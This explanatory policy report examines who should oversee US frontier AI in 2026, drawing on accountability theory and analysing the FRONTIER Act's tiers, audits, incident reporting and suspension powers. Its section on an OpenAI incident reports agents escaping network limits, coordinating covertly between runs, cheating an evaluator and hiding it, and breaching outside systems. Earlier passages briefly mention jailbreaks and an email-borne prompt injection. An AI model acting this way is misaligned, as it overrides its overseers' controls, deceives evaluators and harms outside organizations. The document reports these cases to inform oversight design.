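# Congress and AI developers in frontier AI governance: who should be responsible for oversight, and whether they can carry it out

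## Frontier AI and the bodies that could oversee it

Frontier AI governance consists of the laws, agreements and company practices that shape how developers build, test and release the most capable AI models. The United States has not settled who should be in charge of it. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay asking Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits and a government power to block the training or release of a model. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits the same day on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

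Two months earlier, the White House had asked for the opposite. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including Amodei and Brockman, signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits. Trump told reporters that the companies understood they "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

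Each request assumes that the party receiving it has the knowledge, means and will to do the job. Critics also doubt the motives of those making the requests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve some of the firms it regulates by imposing costs that large developers can afford but startups cannot.

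### Frontier models and the compute threshold

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that developers train the model on a broad range of text, code and other data, and that users can use it for many different tasks.

A definition that changes with the state of the art is awkward for a statute. A company has to know whether the law covers it before it starts training, when nobody can yet say what the model will be able to do. Lawmakers have therefore used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into making the model, which a developer can calculate in advance. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) described that figure as perhaps more than any model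 had used up to then. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above this threshold.

The number is easier to grasp from the way training works. The computer predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, measures its error, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token. A model with one trillion parameters that trains on about 17 trillion tokens therefore needs

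6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶ operations.

A modern AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need about 3,200 years to reach the threshold. Chips in a large cluster seldom run at full speed, but 25,000 running at 40% of full speed would reach it in under four months. Few organizations own that many chips, so the threshold applies to a handful of companies and not to university laboratories or most startups.

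Training compute is still only a proxy for the danger that concerns lawmakers. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, keeps the 10²⁶ threshold in its proposal for a federal law and adds a second condition, $100 million a year of spending on training. But ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* acknowledges that better algorithms may eventually let models below the threshold match today's best, and recommends that a regulator revise the threshold on a fixed schedule and in time replace it with a test of capability. The federal government already uses a capability test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Under Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency makes that decision from classified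 measurements of the models' hacking ability. This test measures danger more directly than compute does, but it covers only one kind of danger and can be used only once a model has been built or is well on the way to being built.

### The severe risks at issue

Proposals for frontier oversight concentrate on a few grave harms. Four of them recur.

Concern about cyberattacks has driven most of the federal action so far. A model that can find software flaws can help owners repair them or intruders exploit them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with this ability, and Fortune (2026) called the administration's subsequent interest in oversight a "policy pirouette".

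Some fear that a model could guide an untrained person through designing and producing a biological weapon. The evidence that Anderljung and colleagues could cite in 2023 came from chemistry. Researchers had set a drug-discovery system to look for toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. That system was too narrow to meet the definition of a frontier model, and it only listed molecules, which would still have to be made into a weapon.

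Loss of control means that a model acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it, for instance because it deceives them. In September 2026, AI companies disclosed new cases in which AI agents, models that carry out software tasks on their own, had breached outside systems during testing. These systems included government websites, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

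The last of the four is AI that speeds up AI research, where the harm is indirect. If models do a growing share of the work of building their successors, capabilities may advance faster than any schedule for reviewing safety standards. ARI wants developers to report on the subject quarterly for this reason. Amodei's essay proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop the next one. This research happens inside the company, so an overseer who examines models only when they reach the public would miss it.

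Other lists run longer. ARI adds large-scale manipulation and chemical and nuclear threats, and the 2026 International AI Safety Report includes mass job displacement.

### Why frontier models are hard to oversee

In the year after ChatGPT appeared, Anderljung and colleagues described three problems that set frontier models apart from other software. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft alongside academics and policy researchers, though authorship did not commit anyone to every claim.

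One difficulty in overseeing frontier AI has been called the unexpected capabilities problem. A model's average error falls smoothly as compute grows, but some skills, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Persian, seemed to appear suddenly. Researchers disputed how real those jumps were, but the problem exists even without them, because users kept discovering abilities after release. Telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and customers could add skills with extra training or by connecting it to other software. A test before release therefore shows only the minimum a model can do, and may miss a good deal.

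Misuse after release was central to what they called the deployment safety problem. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals. Attackers can also hide instructions in material that a model will read, such as an email that directs an AI assistant to send out its user's private data. The harm often depends on context that the developer cannot see, such as whether promotional text will be used in a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

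The third problem was proliferation. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, but running a finished one cost very little, so far more people could misuse a model than could make one. Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week copies of its weights (the files that hold its parameters) were on public websites. A Stanford team then used LLaMA to build an imitation of ChatGPT for less than $600. Thieves could also steal a model before its release, and rules about releases would not prevent that.

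Some of this is now out of date. In 2023 the authors thought that no model then in use had capabilities dangerous enough to meet their own definition, but Mythos has since met it, at least for hacking. Proliferation has also become more pressing. The White House's testing framework takes a hands-off approach to open models, which anyone can download, and Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) pointed to Kimi K3 and Qwen, advanced Chinese models that voluntary cooperation with American companies would never have covered.

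Anderljung and colleagues concluded that self-regulation was a useful first step but probably not enough. They wanted government to help set standards, see inside the development process, and make companies comply.

### The bodies that could do the work

Congress is the only body that can write binding national law on frontier models. A member introduces a bill, and it goes to a committee, which may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it on. Leaders of the majority party then decide whether it gets time on the floor. Both chambers pass bills by simple majority, but ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 of its 100 votes. The two chambers must pass identical text, which becomes law if the president signs it or two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. A bill that has not completed this process when the two-year Congress ends dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce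 it in the next Congress.

The Senate can pass a bill at once by unanimous consent, but only if no senator objects. Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026. The ordinary route was also slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September 17.

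Federal agencies apply the law using only the powers that Congress has given them. The agency most directly concerned with frontier AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes CAISI's evaluations as rigorous and voluntary. In *Kicking the Tires*, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in May that the administration had no authority to make such evaluations compulsory. But agencies can find new uses for powers that Congress granted for other purposes, as the Commerce Department did with export controls the next month.

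State legislatures can regulate companies that do business in their states unless a federal law overrides them. ARI counts three states (California, New York and Illinois) that require developers to publish a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses severe risks and what it will do about them.

Frontier developers train the models and run the first tests. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly lead the US field, which also includes Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. ARI thinks these companies have the deepest technical expertise, and few would dispute that. They can also rewrite their own safety commitments at any time unless a law prevents it.

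Outside evaluators are private groups, such as the research nonprofit METR, that test models or inspect a developer's safety practices. Several bills would have government license them as independent verification organizations, and Amodei has proposed placing evaluators inside the companies. Evaluators depend on others for access and for the power to act on their findings. ARI judges that there is not yet a healthy market for these services.

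### Who has held responsibility, 2023 to December 2026

Congress has never assigned the oversight of frontier models to anyone. Responsibility has moved with executive orders, voluntary agreements and government pressure.

- October 2023 to January 2025: Biden's order gave the federal government reports on the largest training runs. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, test major new models before and after release. Those agreements left out other developers and did not provide for publishing results, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers decided what to release.

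- January 2025 to April 2026: Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office. Developers now worked mainly under safety frameworks of their own writing. California's law, in force from January 2026, made them publish the frameworks without guaranteeing that the contents were adequate.

- May to early June 2026: After the Mythos announcement, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Trump's June 2 order then invited developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The text rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

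- June 12 to July 8, 2026: The Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, its publicly available version. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on use by foreigners; in the event the public lost access altogether. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad release on July 8. The executive branch was now deciding when some models could reach the public. The left-leaning Center for American Progress called this de facto licensing, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called it "a licensing system in disguise".

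- July to October 2026: Members of both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, with audits and incident reports for the largest developers. In early August the administration completed its testing framework but kept the text private. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking on October 13 which models it covered. The September accord, meanwhile, formally left safety checks to the companies and the auditors they would hire.

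- December 2026: On December 3 the White House published dates for the accord. The six companies are to hire external auditors by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by January 31, 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and no date binds the auditors to finish, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. In Congress, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier proposals on December 4, one of them still a discussion draft. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None has become law, and Democrats take control of a new Congress in January.

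## What it means to be responsible for oversight

The three frontier proposals before Congress would make a regulator in the Commerce Department responsible for the most capable models. The September accord leaves much of that responsibility with the companies. "Responsible" can mean four things here, and a proposal may establish one kind of responsibility without the other three.

A duty is a task that a law, a contract or a public promise gives to someone. Authority is the power to make decisions that others must follow. Capacity is the staff, knowledge, access, money and time that the work requires. Accountability is having to explain one's conduct afterwards to someone who can impose consequences. A surgeon normally has all four: patients to treat, the right to decide in the operating room, training and a team, and a licensing board that can revoke the surgeon's license.

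### Accountability and the problem of many hands

The political scientist Mark Bovens gives a widely used definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or audit office. The actor has to explain and justify its actions, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. Under this definition, publishing a report on its own safety tests does not by itself make a company accountable, because ordinary readers can't demand a fuller answer or do much about a poor one.

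*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) applies the idea to AI, separating answerability, the obligation to explain, from the possibility of consequences. The researchers want developers to record who made each important decision, but they call the name "decoration" if the record can change nothing.

The relationship Bovens describes needs an actor, who can be hard to identify in a large organization. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. So many people contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy, because that can punish someone who neither knew about the act nor controlled it. He also rejected blaming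 the whole group, because that treats the person who objected the same as the person who overruled the objection. He preferred to judge each individual by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, though ignorance is a poor excuse if they should have known.

By the time a company releases a frontier model, many people on its staff have helped choose the training environments, decide which tests to run and class some incidents as minor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would make a named person responsible for each such decision and record who challenged it beforehand. They concede that a complex failure cannot always be traced to one person. They also warn that too much personal risk makes people choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients.

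### How the four come apart

Several of the older institutions that Rosenbacke and colleagues collect show one kind of responsibility without another. Under Sweden's 1809 constitution, a royal decision was void unless a minister also signed it. The minister answered for the decision, so the king had authority without accountability. Sweden still has a council of senior judges who publish an opinion on whether a bill is legally sound. They have the duty and the capacity to do this, but parliament can pass the bill anyway.

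When the US aviation regulator certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it had authority but not enough independent capacity. It could refuse to certify an aircraft, but it let Boeing do much of the checking. Two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people.

Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, is harder to classify. It expressed concern about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA may have been too reluctant to use its authority, or that authority may have been too weak, as FINMA itself suggested afterwards when it said its powers needed strengthening.

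Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had the duty to check Enron's accounts and the power to withhold its signature. But Enron was also paying it millions of dollars. Andersen signed, and both firms collapsed. Even the prospect of collapse had not been enough to make the auditor refuse. Andersen lacked the motive to do so, which makes motive a fifth thing to look for besides the four meanings of responsibility.

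In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) warns of "authority without consequence". A developer knows its model best, but it does not answer for what a bank or hospital does with the model and may know little about the circumstances. Wang, who writes from a private company, would give each organization the final say over its own actions with a model, but accepts strong controls on developers where a model may itself be dangerous. Matching authority to consequences works for a bad loan or a mistaken diagnosis, but less well for the severe risks that frontier proposals address, because the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may be neither developers nor customers. This is one reason to give a public body some of the authority.

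### The five tasks of oversight

Oversight itself divides into five tasks, which call on different resources.

| Task | What the overseer does | What the task mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | Decides how much risk is acceptable and what developers must do about it | A mandate to make choices on the public's behalf |
| Obtaining information | Learns what developers are building, what their tests found and what has gone wrong | A right of access, and staff who can interpret what they receive |
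| Testing | Examines models and safeguards directly | Technical skill, access to the systems, computing power and time |
| Deciding whether to allow or stop | Approves, delays or halts training, release or use | Power that binds the developer, and speed |
| Imposing consequences | Fines a developer, orders repairs or withdraws permission after a failure | Independence from the party under judgment, and fair procedure |

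Few institutions are good at all five tasks. Elected legislators have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but most could not test a model's hacking ability. A skilled evaluator could run that test but has less of a claim to decide what risk is acceptable. Conflicts of interest are another reason to give some tasks to different institutions. A company that tests its own product and then rules on the result is a judge in its own case, which English courts were already refusing to allow in 1610.

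Banking shows that such a division can operate for decades. The Basel Committee, made up of central banks and supervisors from 28 jurisdictions, develops common standards. National supervisors apply them and can take away a bank's license or order it to raise more capital. Outside auditors check the accounts.

However, dividing the work can keep test results from reaching anyone with the power to act on them, and each additional body worsens the problem of many hands. Rosenbacke and colleagues think frontier AI already has these problems. Companies build the systems and decide what to do with them, evaluators can examine them and warn of risks, and governments can regulate within their borders, but no structure connects these abilities.

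*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, argues that each party's responsibilities should depend on its actual control over models and applications, its access to information and its ability to respond. The report also assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organization but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Public documents may miss some of what governments do, but the pattern suggests that governments find it easier to set up an oversight body than to equip it.

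### Whether a duty needs the means first

Philosophers have a principle, usually traced to Immanuel Kant, that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has an obligation to do what they are unable to do. Assigning oversight to a body that cannot carry it out also raises a practical problem. If Congress ordered an agency to certify that frontier models are safe, but the agency had no testers and no reliable method, the public would learn nothing from its certificates. The certificates might even do harm, by reassuring people and giving the company something to cite in its defense after an accident. Sociologists have long observed that organizations adopt formal procedures that bring them legitimacy without changing their daily work. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect a similar effect if developers publish their own answers about control, because investors will take this as a sign that someone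 has dealt with the problem.

Institutions seldom acquire the means to do work that nobody has assigned them. An agency with a statutory duty can ask for a budget, recruit specialists and complain to Congress when a company withholds data. The Clean Air Act of 1970 similarly ordered carmakers to cut the main tailpipe pollutants by about 90% before they had the equipment to do so. The carmakers won several delays, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year.

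Bank supervision in the United States began as a private practice. Before the country had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined members when rumors spread about them. It published what it found and suspended or expelled banks that failed the examination. When the government later took over this work by statute, people already knew how to do it.

The two sides are partly talking about different means of oversight. Congress can provide money and staff after it assigns the duty, if it is willing to pay. The law has to grant a right to enter a company's systems, because an agency can't gain that right through practice. Methods are the hardest part. The Clean Air Act could demand an invention because inspectors could measure what came out of a tailpipe, but nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a frontier model is safe. "Ought implies can" still allows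 a duty to acquire an ability that one lacks today. A law imposing that duty would need to give the agency money, access and a deadline, and specify who does the checking in the meantime.

### A definition of control

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as a combination of authority, capacity and accountability. Under their definition, identifiable people or institutions must be able to notice a serious problem, contest the decision behind it, and block, halt or restrict the action before it is too late to change the result. Those people or institutions must also answer for failing to use that ability when they should have. Warning, auditing and recommending are not enough on their own.

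The definition concerns institutional control, not technical control, which is the ability to monitor, constrain or shut down the system. An off switch gives little protection unless someone has the information and authority to decide to use it, and the system responds when they do.

The authors then put three questions to anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier systems:

- Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
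- Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do when they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An organization that claims responsibility for oversight has to name a person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop the work. It also has to say whether anyone has used or tested that power. This standard is demanding for a public statement, but it is useful because a description of a committee would not meet it.

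To support the approach, the paper lists fifty older mechanisms and labels each with the question it bears on. Fourteen concern authority inside an organization, such as the cord that lets any Toyota worker halt the production line. Thirteen concern outside checks, such as the yearly trial in which a jury tests the coins of Britain's Royal Mint. Ten concern pace, including quarantine and the automatic halts on stock exchanges. Eight apply to the whole argument, and the remaining five bear on why answers should be public. The paper concludes that almost every mechanism began as one rule at one point, which one party adopted without waiting for the rest.

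The list shows that societies have kept returning to a few ideas, and it is a good source of designs. But it is not evidence of how often those designs worked, because the authors picked examples to illustrate principles they already held, and a list of famous survivors leaves out the rules that people tried and abandoned. Some entries are not mechanisms, such as the story of Ulysses and the mast, and the 737 MAX, which is included as a failure. The labels record which question an entry concerns but not how it began, so the claim about small beginnings rests on the histories behind the entries. The authors call the examples illustrative analogies and say that they are not evidence that an arrangement will transfer to AI. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, an interest that they disclose.

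### The OpenAI agents incident

A real failure tests these concepts better than analogies do. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got past restrictions on their network access. They communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. No human directed the individual steps. This account comes from *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts set up by the UN General Assembly. The panel drew on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR.

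OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorized traffic in May. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, who rely on the panel's brief, the engineers did not grasp its wider significance until an audit in July. Even with full access to its own systems, the company took about two months to understand what it had seen. Rosenbacke and colleagues caution that one case does not establish a typical delay. The case does show that having access to information is different from being able to interpret it.

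Hugging Face disclosed on July 16 that it had detected and contained an autonomous agent that had intruded into its infrastructure, according to *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, an account by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. The company could defend its own systems but had no authority over the experiment that threatened them.

That authority lay with OpenAI, and the company used some of it. It rebuilt the service the agents had been using and wiped the message board they communicated through. OpenAI had not removed the cause of the problem, and the agents built a new board within days of evaluations restarting. No outside body had an established role in stopping the work. That summer's federal arrangements dealt mainly with models approaching release, and these agents were still in training and evaluation. Rosenbacke and colleagues knew of no frontier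 developer that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

California officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's frontier AI law, Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had opposed that law but later asked the state to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

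Pressure for consequences came mostly from state attorneys general. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Duball notes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California opened an investigation in September and then issued a subpoena, and that press reports described a widening federal inquiry into several developers.

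California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the company ignored obvious signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and that its officials told the state they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the state wants a court order, repayment of losses and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The state also accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It said every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

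These are allegations, but they fit Bovens's account closely. OpenAI has offered explanations. California, the forum in this case, says they are incomplete and wants a court to impose consequences under a general law on unfair business practices rather than one written for frontier AI. Thompson's point about ignorance also applies, because engineers who could not have understood the traffic in May have an excuse that managers who disregarded a clear warning lack. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, ignorance will be a weak defense for the company, whoever inside it was at fault.

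Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the UN panel's brief treats the breach mainly as a fault in the model and neglects failures of corporate oversight, for which liability law already exists. The criticism is fair about emphasis, but the panel did not ignore the company's practices. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the panel says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

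The two diagnoses call for different remedies. If OpenAI neglected precautions that it knew how to take, it needed a stronger motive, which liability could supply. If training produces agents that work around safeguards, punishment alone will not help, because no one yet has a dependable way to prevent this behavior. Both can be true of the same incident. The panel offered options rather than recommendations, but observed that no single organization or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. Anthropic's experience supports this. OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to scan roughly 141,000 transcripts it already had from its own evaluations, and it found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

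### Four questions for each task

A proposal for frontier oversight usually states who has the duty. Whether that body can perform it depends on four conditions, assessed separately for each of the five tasks. The body needs authority, so that a developer must comply even when it objects. It needs the capacity to do the work while the decision can still change. It needs a motive to act, given who pays it and what it stands to lose by saying no. It also needs to be accountable to someone who can question its conduct and impose consequences, including for doing nothing. Another body can sometimes supply what is missing. For example, an evaluator can test a model for a regulator that lacks the skill, provided the findings reach the regulator in time for it to act.

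## How bills in Congress assign the work

The FRONTIER Act divides the five tasks in more detail than any other frontier AI bill in Congress. Most other bills focus on one or two tasks, such as testing a model or shutting it down. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, with two cosponsors from each party.

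### From discussion draft to bill

Obernolte and Trahan began with a much longer discussion draft dated June 2, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It combined rules for frontier developers with job training, fraud penalties and a study of liquid cooling for data centers. The draft put CAISI in charge of licensing private verifiers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary*, it also authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let CAISI pay technical experts more than the usual government scale.

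Groups representing industry, civil society and labor opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported. Industry objected to the audits and data sharing. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the later bill, says more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the draft's override of state laws.

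The sponsors kept the frontier provisions and dropped most of the rest. They cut the deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours, added help with cyber weapons to the dangers the law would cover, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend models. Some critics changed their minds. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI had called the draft "net-negative as written", but King quotes him calling its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

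### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns duties to companies by tier, and companies in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total, but revenue and spending are irrelevant.
- A large frontier developer has also had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, counting its affiliates.
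- A very large frontier developer has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period.

Both upper tiers join the revenue and spending tests with "and", so a developer must meet both. Three hypothetical companies show the effect.

Alder has trained a model using 4 × 10²⁶ operations. Over three years it earned $20 billion and spent $35 billion on AI, so it is a very large developer.

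Birch has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and spent $12 billion, but it has sold nothing. It meets the spending test for the top tier but is in the bottom tier because even the middle tier requires $50 million in revenue. If it earned $60 million, it would move to the middle tier as a large developer. If passing any one test were enough, it would already be in the top tier as a very large developer.

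Cedar earned $9 billion and spent $11 billion, enough to meet both financial tests for the top tier. Its best model took 8 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the compute threshold, so it has no duties under the bill.

King worries about companies like Birch and wants Congress to replace "and" with "or", because a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before it earns anything. The June draft was even laxer. Its lowest tier applied only to companies with more than $50 million in annual revenue, so Birch would have had no obligations under it.

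Cedar illustrates a different weakness, that compute is only a proxy for danger. It will become a poorer proxy as algorithms improve, but the bill lets the regulator raise the threshold and never lower it. King would let the threshold move in either direction and add a test of capability. The sponsors wanted a narrow law. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor, said it was meant for a "handful of companies" and would spare startups (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). A threshold that can only rise serves that purpose, but it would miss a newcomer that builds a dangerous model with less compute.

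The bottom tier's duties are light. By the time it releases a new model, a frontier developer must publish a report on the model's intended uses, restrictions and any risk assessments. Release means giving the model to outsiders for purposes other than developing or evaluating it. If Birch used its model only inside the company, it would not have to publish this report, but it would still have to report serious incidents.

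### Safety frameworks and the people who check them

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain which risk thresholds the company uses, how it tests models against them, how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it internally, and how it secures the model's weights. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have 180 days after enactment to issue minimum requirements for these frameworks. The developer chooses its own thresholds within those requirements.

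An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed its framework. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no license. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. A company could pass this audit by following a weak framework.

Only very large developers must hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Under Secretary, to judge whether their framework is good enough. They must give it access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The verifier looks for "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the FRONTIER Act defines as enough protection that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion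 in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or a violent or property crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

That standard could be lenient. A model with a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage has an expected loss of $100 million, and a popular model's benefits to its users could easily exceed that. A verifier that compared expected values would pass the model, although many of the people exposed to the damage might not accept the risk. The bill requires verifiers to consider probability and magnitude but sets no limit on either. In practice, the Under Secretary, through regulations, and the verifiers, through their own methods, would decide how much risk the public bears.

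The verifier reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about any recommended corrections, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. The Under Secretary receives the outcome within 30 days of the original report. A developer that fails to respond can be fined, but the bill does not itself require the developer to make the corrections. It leaves it to regulations to determine when they are compulsory.

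The bill sets no fixed date for any of this to start. The first developers have a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licenses one that can take on a client, but the bill sets no deadline for that first license. It also lets developers choose their own verifiers, which raises doubts about the verifiers' independence.

### The 72-hour report

Frontier developers of every tier must report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours. The term covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

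The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has happened. OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorized traffic in May 2026, but the company could have argued that the period began only with its audit in July. It could also have disputed that it had lost control, because the FRONTIER Act does not define the phrase. A regulation could add a definition. Settling when the period starts is harder, because a company that does not understand its own logs cannot report the incidents recorded in them.

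The bill requires an incident report to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use, though the Under Secretary can require more by regulation. Large developers must also send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. These summaries cover some of the period before release, when most of the summer's problems occurred.

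A developer that breaks the reporting rules can owe up to $1 million per violation per day. The US Attorney General may sue to collect the penalty, and so may state attorneys general who have signed up to receive the reports.

### The power to suspend a model

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover all three tiers. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

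Before issuing a provisional order, the Secretary must make a preliminary judgment and, unless the danger is too immediate to wait, give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. To make the order last, the Secretary must then issue a final order with a written finding and the facts behind it.

Under the FRONTIER Act, if the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has ten days, until March 11, to request a hearing. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request, so by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order expires after 45 days, on April 15, or a week after the hearing decision if that is sooner. A final order issued before then lasts another 90 days, until about mid-July. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time. Each renewal requires a fresh finding, and the Act sets no limit on the number of renewals.

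At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer the information behind it. But the Secretary also decides whether the evidence is adequate, or picks an officer to conduct the hearing. The developer normally can't go to an independent judge until the order is final, though it can bring constitutional challenges earlier. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn the order if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court rules otherwise.

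Defying an order would carry a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation. Each day counts separately, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $300 million. A person who willfully breaks an order could also face a criminal fine of up to $1 million and ten years in prison.

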